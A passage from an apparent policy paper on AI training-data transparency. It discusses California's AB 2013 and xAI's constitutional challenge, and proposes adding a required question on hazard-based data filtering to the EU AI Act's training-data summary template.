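California already asks developers about data cleaning in more general terms. Its training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers AI systems released since the start of 2022. It requires each developer to publish a high-level summary on 12 topics, including whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified its datasets, and for what purpose (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has no general exemption for open-weight models.

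This topic covers lawful content as well as illegal content, unlike section 3.2 of the EU template. A developer that removed lawful virology papers for safety has modified its data for a purpose, so a truthful and complete answer should disclose that some kind of safety filter exists. It might not disclose which subjects were filtered, because "we filtered the data for quality and safety" is a high-level answer to both parts of the question.

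The published answers have been vague. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and data from partnerships, and that xAI also names broad categories. A reader of OpenAI's page therefore could not tell whether the company had filtered CBRN content from a given model's training data.

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston noted that Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic referred readers to its model cards for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston could not find those dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston also complained that the document did not explain how Anthropic filters its data. Even so, Johnston thought Anthropic's disclosure might be the best of the three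 companies'.

Johnston criticises AB 2013 as well as the developers' answers, because the law requires details such as the date a developer first used a dataset, but not whether the data contains information about biological weapons or what specific steps the developer took to filter it. This criticism is mostly fair. The topic on cleaning does require developers to say something about filtering, but they can do so without mentioning weapons.

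The law may not survive in its present form, because xAI has sued California over it. xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, that its terms are too vague, and that having to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. Popular AI reports that on 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law. The judge treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

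xAI appealed. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California told the appeals court that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supported the law in a brief filed in July. As Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, it argued that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products should face a relaxed standard of review. At the hearing on 18 November, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

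The First Amendment does not apply in the EU, though a provider could make similar arguments under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. California's experience is more useful as a guide to drafting. Shen, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that transparency rules often miss their aims because policymakers give too little thought to research on which disclosures work. A question about hazard filters should name the hazards, because a provider can answer an open question about the purpose of data cleaning with "safety".

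### A question for the template

The Commission could add the following required question to section 1.3, which already covers the general characteristics of the training data:

> Is the training data missing material on any of these subjects because that material could help someone cause serious harm, even if it was lawful? Tick all that apply: biological weapons; chemical weapons; radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber weapons; another subject (name it); none.

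The instructions would need to specify that material the provider masked or cut down counts as missing, so that the question covers token-level filtering and OpenAI's halving of some biology datasets. They would also need to specify that the provider should include filters it knows other people applied to its datasets, but should not list documents, keywords or thresholds.

The "none" option matters as much as the others because a blank could currently mean either that a provider has no filter or that it chose not to mention one. If the question were added, a blank would be an incomplete answer, and the AI Office could ask the provider to correct it.

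The table shows how some developers would answer, judging by what they have already disclosed.

| Model | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI's filtered model | Biological weapons |
| EleutherAI's unfiltered model | None |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Biological, chemical, and radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, because "safety" filtering could mean any of these or none |
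| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Unknown |

The question would not reveal how strict a filter is. A provider that ran a ten-word blocklist could tick "biological weapons" and look as careful as one that had removed 8% of its documents. Asking for the share of data removed, in broad bands, would help, but providers would have to keep separate figures for each subject. Even without those figures, researchers could use the answers to decide what to test and whom to ask for more.

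### Would the question fit the Act?

The main legal objection is that Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary of "the content used for training", and a provider did not use the material it removed. The European Commission reads these words literally in another context. Its notice does not require providers to disclose data that a model only looks up while answering a question, because the Act refers to "training". A provider could argue on the same grounds that the summary need not cover removed papers.

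The first of two good replies is that the template already asks about material kept out of the training data, in the fields on copyright opt-outs and illegal content. This shows how the Commission understands its powers, but a court could find that those fields also exceed them.

The better reply is that a gap is a characteristic of the data that remains. "Scientific text, excluding material on biological weapons" describes the content used for training more accurately than "scientific text" does. The proposed question therefore covers only what the training data is missing, not everything the provider deleted. It is also general enough for the summary, which under the Act's recital should not be "technically detailed".

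The purpose of the summary may be a harder problem, because the Commission ties the required details to people's rights under EU law. It is easier to show that copyright holders need a list of websites than that researchers need a list of hazards. The Commission could rely on the research purpose in its own notice, which would reasonably support one multiple-choice question but not a demand for thresholds or removed documents.

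The Commission could take less legal risk by keeping the form's structure and adding "subjects excluded for safety reasons" to the examples under "other relevant characteristics". But that field is flexible, so some providers would decide a filter was not relevant, and readers still could not tell from a blank whether a provider had filtered its data. If the courts rejected a required question, lawmakers would have to amend Article 53.

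### The cost to small providers

For most small providers, answering would take a few minutes. A firm that built a hazard filter knows which subjects it targeted, and a firm that didn't build one can tick "none" unless it knows that someone else filtered its data. Neither would have to search its training data or reconstruct old records, as it might if it had to identify every copyrighted work. A firm that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model would answer only for the data it added.

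Datasets compiled by other people would cause the most difficulty. A small firm might download a public collection without knowing that its compilers had removed papers on pathogens. The question should therefore cover only filters the firm knows about, and the instructions should make clear that the firm need not investigate further. Some filters would go undisclosed, but readers could often find them in the documentation of any large public dataset the firm had named.

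A small firm might worry more about the fine than the paperwork, since the €15 million ceiling applies however little the firm earns. The Commission could reduce that worry by saying it will ask for a correction before considering a fine when a firm makes an honest mistake. It should also state that "none" is an acceptable answer, because otherwise a firm might run a superficial filter just to avoid ticking "none".
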